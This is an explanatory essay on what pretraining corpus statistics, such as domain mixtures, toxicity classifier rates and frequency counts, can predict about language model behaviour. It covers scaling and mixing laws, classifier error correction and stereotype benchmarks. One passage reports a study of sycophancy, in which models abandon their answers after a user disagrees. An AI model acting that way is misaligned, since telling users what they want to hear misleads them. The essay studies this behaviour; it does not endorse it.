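# What aggregate statistics about a pretraining corpus reveal about model dispositions

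## What are corpus statistics, and what would it mean for them to predict a disposition?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, which contains web pages, books, papers and computer code and now runs to trillions of words. A corpus statistic is a figure computed over all or a large part of the corpus, such as the share that is code or the number of documents that give a certain person's birthday. Researchers compute these figures to document what went into a model. They also hope to predict how the model will behave, such as which opinions it will express or how often it will produce insults. No one could read such a corpus in a lifetime, so summary figures are almost the only descriptions of the whole corpus that a person can take in.

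### From corpus to assistant

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model works through the corpus and assigns a probability to each next token. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Late in the process, many developers switch to selected data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage, called midtraining, as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate, meaning the size of each adjustment, shrinks. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training on conversations and on preferences between answers turns it into an assistant.

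The Allen Institute for AI released all the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models, so we can see how much data each stage of training used. For the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (including a stage on long documents) and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training therefore accounts for about 0.7% of the tokens, but this percentage doesn't measure its influence on behaviour.

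The training stages also overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining data that is about 14% instruction examples and worked reasoning, which one would expect only in post-training. That material would make up roughly 0.24% of the pretraining and midtraining data combined, but this share doesn't show that the model is trained on it near the end.

### Capabilities and dispositions

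A disposition is something a model tends to do, whereas a capability is something it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in similar words, but calls the tendency a "propensity". Whether a model can write a working function that sorts a list is a question of capability. If a user describes a quarrel at work and asks whether to show how hurt they feel or stay composed, a capable model could argue for either, so the advice it gives over many such questions is a disposition. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested models as advisers in social situations and found that they encouraged emotional expression where people favoured composure.

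Capabilities and propensities interact. A model that habitually answers when it doesn't know will lose marks on any test that penalises guessing, however much it knows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that forecasts of performance improve when they include propensities as well as capabilities.

Dispositions are harder to measure, though, and a corpus statistic cannot predict a disposition that the test doesn't measure reliably. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* found a considerable gap between the values that models report in questionnaires and the ones their advice reveals. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title and cites earlier findings that minor changes in a prompt shift the answers. Some differences between models still seem measurable. *EigenBench*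 (2025) scored five models on value alignment, each under five different personas set by the prompt. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained the other 21%. Differences between corpora could therefore account for at most 21% of the variance in that experiment, and that share also includes any effects of differences in post-training and architecture.

### Four families of statistics

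Most corpus statistics are composition shares, rates from classifiers, concentration indices or frequency counts. A made-up corpus of 10,000 documents can illustrate all four.

| Source | Documents | Unique tokens | Passes in training | Tokens seen in training | Documents flagged as toxic | Largest publisher's share of unique tokens | Documents giving a certain botanist's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
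| Web pages | 9,000 | 6.0M | 1 | 6.0M | 130 | 2% | 2 |
| Code | 600 | 1.0M | 3 | 3.0M | 6 | 30% | 0 |
| Science papers | 300 | 2.5M | 1 | 2.5M | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| Encyclopaedia | 100 | 0.5M | 2 | 1.0M | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 10.0M | | 12.5M | 140 | 15% | 3 |

A composition share is the fraction of the corpus that one part makes up. For example, code makes up 3.0 million of the 12.5 million tokens the model is trained on, or 24%. The parts can be kinds of source, as in this example, or languages or topics. The shares by kind of source are called the domain mixture.

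Classifier rates come from a program that reads each document and guesses whether it has some property. One such program flagged 140 of 10,000 documents as toxic, a rate of 1.4%. Whether a document is toxic is a judgement, and the program gets some of those judgements wrong. A document's provenance, by contrast, is usually recorded.

Concentration indices measure how far the text depends on a few publishers. The simplest is the largest publisher's share. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all the shares. If three publishers supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the science text, the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Its reciprocal is about 2.2, so the science text is as concentrated as if 2.2 equal publishers had supplied it. The composition share doesn't measure this concentration, since it would be the same if 300 publishers had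 supplied the text.

Frequency counts record how often a particular item appears in a corpus, such as a fact, a name, or a pair of words in the same document. For example, three documents give the botanist's birth year. Shares and rates describe the bulk of a corpus, while counts like this one describe its tail of rarely mentioned items, which includes most individual facts.

### Documents, unique tokens, tokens seen

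Code is 6% of the invented corpus by documents, 10% by unique tokens and 24% by tokens seen in training. All three figures are correct. Science papers are 3%, 25% and 20% by the same measures. Their share rises from the first measure to the second because papers are long, and falls in the third because the developer chose to repeat other data but not papers.

Real corpora shift just as much. The following shares are based on Ettinger and colleagues' counts for Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. The pool is the cleaned text available, and the training mix is the text used to train the model.

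| Source | Share of pool documents | Share of pool tokens | Share of tokens in the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 97.0% | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Science PDFs | 1.0% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The figure for science PDFs is ten times larger in the second column than in the first, purely because the documents are long. Code gets no such increase from length, but its figure more than quadruples after the second column because the developers repeated the code about three times and dropped much of the web text. They also repeated the web pages that a quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times, and discarded the low-scoring ones.

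Tokens seen in training are the natural unit for predicting behaviour, since each one contributes to an adjustment of the model. But counting them overstates the effect of repeated text. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Removing duplicates, which cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, creates the opposite problem. A notice that a thousand sites had copied word for word would then count once, so later frequency counts would miss how widely it had spread.

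### Counting at scale

With billions of documents a researcher can either take a sample or build machinery that counts everything.

Reservoir sampling is the standard way to sample a corpus too big to hold in memory. To draw *k* documents, the program starts with the first *k* it reads. It then adds each later document, number *i*, with probability *k*/*i*, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. A document already in the sample survives this step with probability 1 − (*k*/*i*)(1/*k*) = (*i* − 1)/*i*. Each earlier document had probability *k*/(*i* − 1) of being in the sample before the step, so its probability afterward is *k*/*i*, the same as the new document's. All documents read so far are therefore equally likely to be in the sample, and the program can run without being given the corpus's length. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron,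 Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used this method to draw samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents.

Samples of that size are large enough to estimate shares and rates. If 0.5% of documents have some property, a sample of 200,000 gives that share to within about 0.03 percentage points (a 95% margin). But such samples are nearly useless for counting how often a particular fact appears. Dolma 3's training mix has 3.87 billion documents, so a sample of 500,000 includes about one in 7,700, and a fact that appears in a thousand documents will most likely be missing from the sample.

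It is feasible to count what an entire pretraining corpus contains. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching text and ran them on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The counts are exact when the possible values are few enough to hold in memory, such as languages or document lengths. There are too many distinct ten-word strings for that, so the program assigns each string to a slot in a fixed-size table and adds one to that slot whenever the string appears. Different strings sometimes share a slot, so the totals for the most common strings can be too high but never too low. The search tool is an index that returns every document containing a given phrase, but it matches only exact wording and misses the same fact stated in other words.

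On C4, a cleaned web crawl of 365 million documents, almost the whole battery of analyses took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost an estimated $443. Counting the documents from each web domain took under six minutes, and counting the tokens took about three and a half hours. The domain with the most documents is nytimes.com, while patents.google.com has the most tokens.

Many properties can't be found by searching for a string, so the tools use classifiers to measure them. Language identification is the most routine example. Elazar and colleagues gave each document one language label and found that OpenWebText, a reproduction of the data behind OpenAI's GPT-2 model, was 99.68% English. Yet a random sample of 25 words that occur only once in the corpus included words from twelve other languages. A single label per document misses any text that isn't in the document's main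 language. Figures for a corpus's composition can also depend on classifiers. The Olmo 3 team used one classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics and another to sort each topic into 20 quality tiers, so the topic shares of Dolma 3 depend partly on how well those classifiers work.

How to measure toxicity is much less settled. Elazar and colleagues used a trained classifier and a list of offensive terms. In C4, the classifier flagged 5.75% of documents and the list flagged 0.01%. C4's makers had already used a different word list to remove pages, so a second list finds almost nothing. Of the ten corpora, the list flagged the highest share of documents, 17%, in peS2o, which consists of academic papers.

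Document length probably contributes to that. Both methods flag a whole document if they flag any part of it, and the median document has 4,582 tokens in peS2o and 227 in C4. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand. A harmless page of 10 sentences then has a 1% chance of being flagged, and a harmless paper of 200 sentences has an 18% chance. Two corpora with the same amount of toxic text per token can therefore have quite different rates of flagged documents.

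### When the classifier is wrong about something rare

Suppose that only 50 of the 10,000 documents in the invented corpus are toxic, a true share of 0.5%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the toxic documents, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged. It therefore flags 40 toxic documents and about 100 of the 9,950 harmless ones, which accounts for the 140 flagged documents. The measured share is 1.4%, nearly three times the true share, and more than two thirds of the flagged documents are harmless. Both problems get worse as the class gets rarer, because the false alarms come from the large harmless majority and their number hardly changes as the true share falls.

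Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the damage on average:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395 / 0.79 = 0.005, which is the true rate of 0.5%.

The correction requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. If the researcher assumes it is 98.7%, the corrected share drops to 0.12%. At 99.3% the share rises to 0.88%, and at 98.5% it turns negative. These shifts are much larger than the earlier sampling error of 0.03 points, and for rare properties the sample size seldom limits the accuracy. Estimating a specificity near 99% to within 0.3 points takes roughly 4,000 hand-checked harmless documents, ideally from the same corpus.

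For prediction, it matters a great deal whether the classifier's error rates are the same everywhere. If it has the same sensitivity and specificity on two corpora, the measured difference between them is the true difference times 0.79 (the denominator in the formula). The difference shrinks, but the order of the corpora does not change, and neither does any correlation. If the classifier does worse on forum slang than on news, the order can flip. Unequal error rates can also distort the comparison between two classes within one corpus. On a test set of news articles, the political classifier of Ceron and colleagues recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. Given equal numbers of each, and ignoring false positives, it would count about four left-leaning articles for every five right-leaning ones.

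### Three things "predict" can mean

Even when both are measured well, the claim that a corpus statistic predicts a disposition can rest on a comparison across models, a comparison across topics within one model, or a deliberate change to the data.

The comparison across models tests whether, among many models trained on different corpora, those with more of something in the corpus show more of some behaviour. For example, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, gathered 92 open models and fitted a regression to predict their benchmark scores from their design, including domain shares taken from each model's documentation. If a regression like this works on models it was not fitted to, it can be used to forecast roughly what a new model of the same general sort will probably score, given its data mixture. This does not justify advice to change the mixture, because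 developers who use a lot of code also differ from the rest in when they trained, how they filtered and how much they could spend, and the regression may be picking up any of those differences. Liu and colleagues call their analyses observational and leave causal claims to experiments.

A comparison across topics holds the model fixed and tests whether it leans furthest on the topics where its corpus leans furthest, as Ceron and colleagues did for eight policy issues. The model's size and architecture are the same for every topic, so they can't explain why it leans further on some topics than others. Other explanations remain possible. For example, the people who rate answers during post-training may hold much the same views as the people who write web pages, and then corpus and model would agree topic by topic even if pretraining had no effect on the model's leanings. Ceron and colleagues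 describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

A correlation across topics also doesn't show whether a model's overall level of support matches that of its corpus. If a corpus supports three policies with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a model supports them at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is 1, even though the model supports every policy much more strongly than the corpus does. Such a result only justifies a ranking of topics for that model. Testing whether a model trained on a different corpus would rank them differently requires a second model.

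Deliberate change means running a controlled experiment, in which researchers train two or more models that are identical except for the data under study and compare them. Liu and colleagues followed up their regression with a few runs of this kind on models of 460 million parameters. To choose the mixture for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained swarms of tiny models, about five for every domain in the mixture, each with its own random proportions, and fitted a regression from the proportions to performance. This is also a regression, but the experimenters set the proportions themselves, so the developers' budgets and habits cannot explain the pattern. Of the three designs, only this one directly supports a claim that more of one thing in the corpus causes more of another in the model.

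The shares of a corpus add up to 100%, so raising the share of code means lowering the share of something else. The effect may depend on what the code replaces, such as forum posts or textbooks. The tiny models also had only 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the largest Olmo 3, and the experimenters scored them, before any post-training, on how well they predicted the text of benchmark tasks. Applying the results to the behavior of a finished assistant requires a further assumption, which might be false. People make that assumption because controlled experiments on large models are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and a controlled experiment at that size needs at least two such models.

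### Many models, few corpora

Because experiments are expensive, researchers will keep relying heavily on comparisons across existing models. But the number of models compared can overstate the amount of independent evidence, because their training data overlaps. Open corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies the general web text that makes up 76% of Olmo 3's training mix, and C4 derives from it too. Compilers also reuse each other's data. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA model, come from C4.

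They also found that exact copies common to three or more corpora make up less than 1% of any one of them, but exact matching misses a lot of overlap. The academic corpus peS2o is a cleaned-up version of another corpus, S2ORC, yet the two have no exactly matching documents because the cleaning changed the formatting.

Liu and colleagues count each combination of architecture and training data as a separate model, so their 92 models include several sizes trained on the same corpus and represent fewer than 92 corpora. Avoiding direct overlap between corpora does little to make the cases independent. Ceron and colleagues picked three model families with no training datasets in common, and the political stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora still correlated at 0.96 on average.

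This hurts a regression in two ways. First, cases that resemble each other carry less information than the same number of independent cases. For *n* cases with a correlation of *r* between any two, the effective number for estimating an average is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), so twenty models that correlate at 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. Second, a regression can estimate the effect of a statistic only from differences in that statistic, and halving the spread among the corpora reduces precision as much as discarding three quarters of the models. A weak correlation among models with near-identical corpora is therefore poor evidence that the statistic does not matter. If nearly every model has a disposition, a feature common to all the corpora could well be its cause, and no comparison among those models could detect it.

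## How much does the mix of domains explain?

The domain mixture explains a good deal of how well a base model writes code. It has been shown to explain much less about dispositions, partly because few people have studied the question. Developers often publish each domain's share of the corpus even when they don't release the corpus itself, so these shares are the easiest corpus statistic to use in a regression across models.

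### Ninety-two open models

Liu and colleagues collected 92 base models dating from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded its size, number of training tokens, architectural details, and whatever its makers had disclosed about the shares of web text, code, books, reference works, academic text and English in its training data. They then tested whether adding the details of architecture and training data improves a forecast based on size and token count alone.

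They made their forecasts with boosted decision trees. A decision tree predicts a score through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether code exceeds 20% of the data. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. Trees can handle a feature that matters only above a certain level, but they can't extrapolate beyond the range of models used to fit them.

A method this flexible could overfit a sample of 92 models, so the researchers used cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees on two, and predicted the scores of the third, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They began with model size and token count as features, then repeatedly added whichever feature cut the prediction error most, until no addition reduced it further.

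The extra features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by between about 3% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and 28% on Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short Python functions, the error fell from 8.08 to 6.93 percentage points. The share of code in the training data mattered a lot, and models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on several tests of ordinary language.

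These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The procedure kept a feature only if it lowered the error, so the longer list of features was very unlikely to do worse than the shorter one. The p-values are tiny (about 10⁻¹⁷ in one case), but they come from 50 random seeds on the same models. They rule out a lucky split but are weak evidence of how well the forecast would do on 92 other models. If the groups were random, many held-out models also shared a corpus with models in the fitting data.

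### Web text and truthfulness

TruthfulQA comes closest of the benchmarks to measuring a disposition. Its 817 questions target popular misconceptions, so a model can fail by repeating what people commonly write. Scores also depend on what the model knows, so they don't measure that tendency alone.

Scale predicts TruthfulQA scores poorly. A standard curve in model size and token count explains 29% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.29), the lowest of all the benchmarks. But the scores also vary little, so guessing the median for every model gives an average error of only 3.72 points. Trees that use only size and token count reduce the error to 2.75, and adding the other features reduces it by about another half a point, to 2.29.

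Liu and colleagues summarise one result as a negative association between web data and truthfulness, but the measure of web data comes from the models' own writing. The researchers had each model write thousands of passages from an empty prompt and used another model to sort them by type, as a stand-in for mixtures that developers hadn't disclosed. The trees for TruthfulQA use the share of those passages that look like web pages. The documented share of web text was also a candidate, but the selection procedure never picked it. Of the five features the procedure added to model size and token count, three describe the models' writing, one is a detail of architecture, and one is the documented share of English.

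Models that write like web pages when given no prompt also tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. This is a correlation between two behaviours of the same model, and either a corpus full of web text or some habit of the developers could cause both. Recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi, produce more question words when they write freely, which suggests that their training included question-and-answer material. That material might help on a question-answering test regardless of the share of web text. Documented domain shares are missing for many models, and a variable with missing values is less likely to be chosen in this kind of selection.

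A small experiment tested the causal version by training three models of 460 million parameters on 30%, 50% and 90% web text, keeping the other sources in fixed proportion to one another. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.86%, 28.40% and 28.03%, respectively. Accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, as predicted, but the total drop was only about seven questions out of 817, and there was only one run per mixture. The 95% margin of error on each score is about three percentage points.

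Liu and colleagues expected accuracy to be too coarse at this size, so they also computed a loss that compares the probabilities of the best true answer and the best false one, where lower is better. The loss was 0.2363 with 30% web text, 0.2342 with 50% and 0.2462 with 90%. The 50% mixture therefore did slightly better than the 30% one, which was the only exception to their predictions that they reported. Each model had completed only a tenth of its planned training schedule. The runs weakly support the hypothesis, and I would not expect them to change a sceptic's mind much.

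Their runs on code showed a clear effect on a capability at a scale where the effect on truthfulness was barely detectable. Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% cut the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.533 to 1.331, while the loss on Lambada rose only from 3.406 to 3.426.

### A scaling law with domains in it

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) includes the domain shares in an explicit formula. The study covers 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, 11 benchmarks, and eight domains: books, code, encyclopaedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web pages.

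They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss falls with scale. Loss measures how improbable a model finds the correct text, so lower is better:

loss = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. The last term is the part of the loss that more data would remove. Its logarithm, log B − β log D, counts all tokens equally.

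The next step is to split log D by domain. Let u_k be the share of domain k, so that the corpus has u_k·D tokens from it. Then log(u_k·D) = log u_k + log D. Multiply this by u_k and add up over all the domains. Because the shares sum to one, log D comes through whole:

log D = Σ u_k log(u_k·D) + H, where H = −Σ u_k log u_k

H is the entropy of the mixture, which is zero for a single domain and largest when the domains have equal shares. So far nothing has changed except the way of writing log D. Now let the exponent differ by domain, replacing β with β + γ_k inside the sum. The β parts add back up to β log D, and what remains is

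log(data term) = log B − β log D − Σ γ_k u_k log(u_k·D)

or, without logarithms, data term = B·D^(−β) × Π (u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k), where Π means multiplying over the domains.

If every γ is zero, this is the ordinary law. A positive γ means tokens from the domain lower the loss on that benchmark faster than the common rate β, and a negative γ means they lower it more slowly. For HumanEval, the fitted values include +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code, −0.45 for web text and −0.90 for books.

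Suppose a developer changes a corpus of 100 billion tokens from 90% web text and 10% code to 80% and 20%. With the HumanEval coefficients, the logarithm of the data term falls by about 2.31. Adding code accounts for 1.14 of that and removing web text for 1.17, so about half of the predicted benefit comes from having less web text. The size of the drop has no direct meaning, because Hamidieh and colleagues converted the scores on each benchmark to ranks and spread them along a bell curve before fitting.

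On held-out models, adding the domain terms raised R² from 0.41 to 0.92 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.88 on MBPP, another test of Python programming. The median R² over all benchmarks was 0.906. A second version of the law adds a bonus or penalty for pairs of domains that occur together. The fitted bonuses were large for code with mathematics and code with science, but the median rose only to 0.912.

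The improvement on code is large because token count alone predicts code performance so poorly, since a model can be trained on 100 billion tokens that include no programs. Still, two features of the design help these numbers. First, more than half of the models solved no HumanEval problems, so the researchers used a score based on the probability each model assigned to the reference solution. Across the models, that score has a correlation of −0.54 with the share of problems solved on HumanEval and −0.39 on MBPP. Second, 30 of the 52 models come from DataDecide, a suite of models with the same architecture trained on deliberately varied corpora, some with the code removed. This gives the coefficients better causal support than most observational data would, but it also means that a held-out model usually has close relatives among the models used for the fit.

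To test the coefficients, Hamidieh and colleagues then trained new models for three benchmarks, using the mixture that the law ranked best, the one it ranked worst, and an even mixture of seven domains. The table gives the loss in bits per byte.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Even mixture | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 30M | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30M | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
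| IFEval (following instructions) | 30M | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval (code) | 150M | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 150M | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 150M | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, though some were easy to predict. For HumanEval, the best mixture was half mathematics and 40% code, and the worst was half books and 40% encyclopaedia. Most programmers could have ranked those two without a fitted law. The even mixture is a harder test. It beat the predicted best on IFEval with the smaller models, and it lost to the predicted worst on GSM8K with the larger ones. Still, it is impressive that the law got the direction right for a mixture with 50% mathematics, which is far outside the range it was fitted on, because mathematics never exceeds a few percent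 of the data in the 52 original models.

### Mixing laws

A developer who can train many small models doesn't have to rely on mixtures that other people happened to choose. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, fixed the model size and the number of tokens and varied only the shares. They began with models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For more domains they settled on this formula:

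loss_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij share_j)

Here loss_i is the loss on text from domain i, and c_i is the part that changing the mixture cannot remove. The constant k_i sets the size of the removable part, and t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i.

Take an invented corpus of code and web text, with these two laws:

loss on code = 0.7 + 1.5 exp(−2 × code share)

loss on web text = 2.6 + exp(−1 × web share)

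| Code share | Web share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.93 | 3.01 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.61 | 3.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 3.21 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.03 | 3.38 |

Each further increase in the share of code lowers the loss on code by a bit less and raises the loss on web text by a bit more. If the developer cares equally about both, the average loss is lowest at about 70% code. If code counts for 20% and web text for 80%, the best share of code is about 24%. The developer can use the law to find the best mixture only after deciding how much each domain matters.

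Because the domain shares sum to one, the data can determine only the differences between the t coefficients, not the sign of any one of them. Ye and colleagues read a negative t as evidence that a domain helps, and that reading needs some care. In the example, the loss on code has t = −2 for code and t = 0 for web text, which makes web text look neutral. Changing these to −1 and +1, and k from 1.5 to 0.55, gives the same loss for every mixture but makes web text look harmful.

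The law predicts loss well. In a test with three domains, Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the loss on eight others. The average error for the loss on code was 0.04, compared with 0.88 for a guess halfway between the extremes. *Aioli* (2024) checked the same formula in six data settings and found an average R² of 0.991.

Developers use such laws mainly to choose a mixture before an expensive run. Ye and colleagues trained models of up to 410 million parameters, extrapolated their losses to a larger scale, and picked a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model. A model trained on the default mixture would have needed an estimated 48% more training steps to match it. They also used the law to work out how much Python code they could add when further training an existing model without worsening its performance on the original data.

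The formula has no term for model size, but the best mixture can change with scale, so *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports experiments in which mixtures chosen with a newer law gave lower loss than those chosen with the exponential one. These improvements all concern loss, which changes smoothly with the domain shares. A behaviour that appeared abruptly above some threshold would need a different kind of formula.

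### Shares that move together

Regressions on existing models also suffer from collinearity, meaning that the domain shares rise and fall together. When two explanatory variables correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

Hamidieh and colleagues study 52 models whose training data is divided into eight domains, but two combinations of the domain shares account for 95% of the variance in the mixtures. One is mostly the share of code. The other combines the shares of books, science and legal text, which rise and fall together. This is because thirteen of the models were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection with about 30% web text, 27% science and 15% books, while web text makes up 69 to 97% of the data for the others.

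Suppose someone found that models trained on more books were more polite. Those would largely be the models trained on the Pile, which also have more science, more legal text and less web text, and which come from only two model families. How much of the politeness a regression attributes to books, rather than to these other differences, would depend partly on the researcher's choice of penalty for large coefficients. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore describe their coefficients as sensitivities along the directions in which the observed mixtures differ.

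The sample also depends on which models developers decide to release. If they publish a model only when its scores clear some bar, a model with a harmful mixture gets published only when something else, such as better filtering, made up for it. The mixture will then look less harmful among published models than it is. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of selection, along with fashions in data that change from year to year. They corrected their architecture estimates for one form of publication bias, but no correction can recover unreleased models.

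This problem could be worse for dispositions. A developer who finds that a base model is unusually offensive may well filter the data again and retrain, so no regression would include the mixture responsible.

### From losses to dispositions

Nearly all the outcomes measured in this literature are losses or scores on capability tests. Liu and colleagues say they did not focus on safety or societal bias. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to regress measures of safety, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or values on the domain mixtures of many models. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) regresses sycophancy on properties of languages, such as their script, rather than on domain mixtures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the relationship between the contents of pretraining data and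 emergent behaviour as a subject for research.

The closest substitute is a comparison of stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from DataDecide, all with the same architecture of about a billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. Its two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

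| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a mixed corpus | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of instruction examples | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web crawl | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| The most "educational" 3% of DCLM-Baseline | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Removing a whole source, even Reddit, changes either score by less than a point, and the margins of error are more than two points each way. The CrowS-Pairs score fell much more, by seven points, in the last row, where the corpus includes only the pages a classifier rated most educational. The last two corpora are both web text, so a table of domain shares would show no difference between them. The StereoSet score changed by only two points, though, so the effect may depend on the test.

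The scores are also quite noisy. Yahia and colleagues looked at ten smaller models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds, and their scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Across the 25 corpora, the standard deviations were 1.8 and 1.1. If seeds matter as much for the larger models, about half of the variance one might attribute to the data is due to chance. Domain shares could explain at most the other half, and a regression would have only 25 cases from which to estimate their effects.

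For sycophancy, the timing of the data may matter as well as the mix. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models from 10 families through training. They gave each model a moral question and an answer it had supposedly already given, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instruction examples was added. Other things changed at that point too, so the instruction examples may not be the whole cause.

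Instruction examples make up so little of Olmo 3's corpus that they would not be visible in a table of domains. Apertus, another open model, also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until post-training began. A regression on each domain's share of the whole corpus would also leave out when the model trained on that domain, and Olmo 3's score jumped during the last small portion of the data.

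## Does toxic text in the corpus make a toxic model?

Toxic text in the corpus makes a base model more toxic. In experiments on models of about a billion parameters, though, including some toxic text in pretraining also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, so the model trained with it ended up less toxic than the model trained without it. In both findings, what counts as toxic depends on an automatic classifier, and researchers have usually used the same one for most of the past decade.

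### How a classifier scores toxicity

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition, so the classifier learned a broader category than the published one.

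Reading a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of toxicity overstates the chance that a page from an ordinary corpus is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, but *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimates that toxic pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora it examined. Suppose the true share is 3%, and 0.7 is the correct probability for an even split. Multiplying the even-split odds of 0.7/0.3 by 0.03/0.97, the odds that any given page is toxic, gives 0.072, or a probability of about 7%.

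Turning these scores into a rate requires a threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tests five thresholds on the Pile and on a version of C4 without its usual word filter. It also tests the word filter itself.

| Method | Share of C4 flagged | Share of the Pile flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Score above 0.9 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
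| Score above 0.7 | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| Score above 0.3 | 39.2% | 39.9% |
| Word list | 21.4% | 29.3% |

Jigsaw's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so C4's toxicity rate could reasonably be 5% or 39%. The word list and the lowest threshold even reverse which corpus ranks as more toxic.

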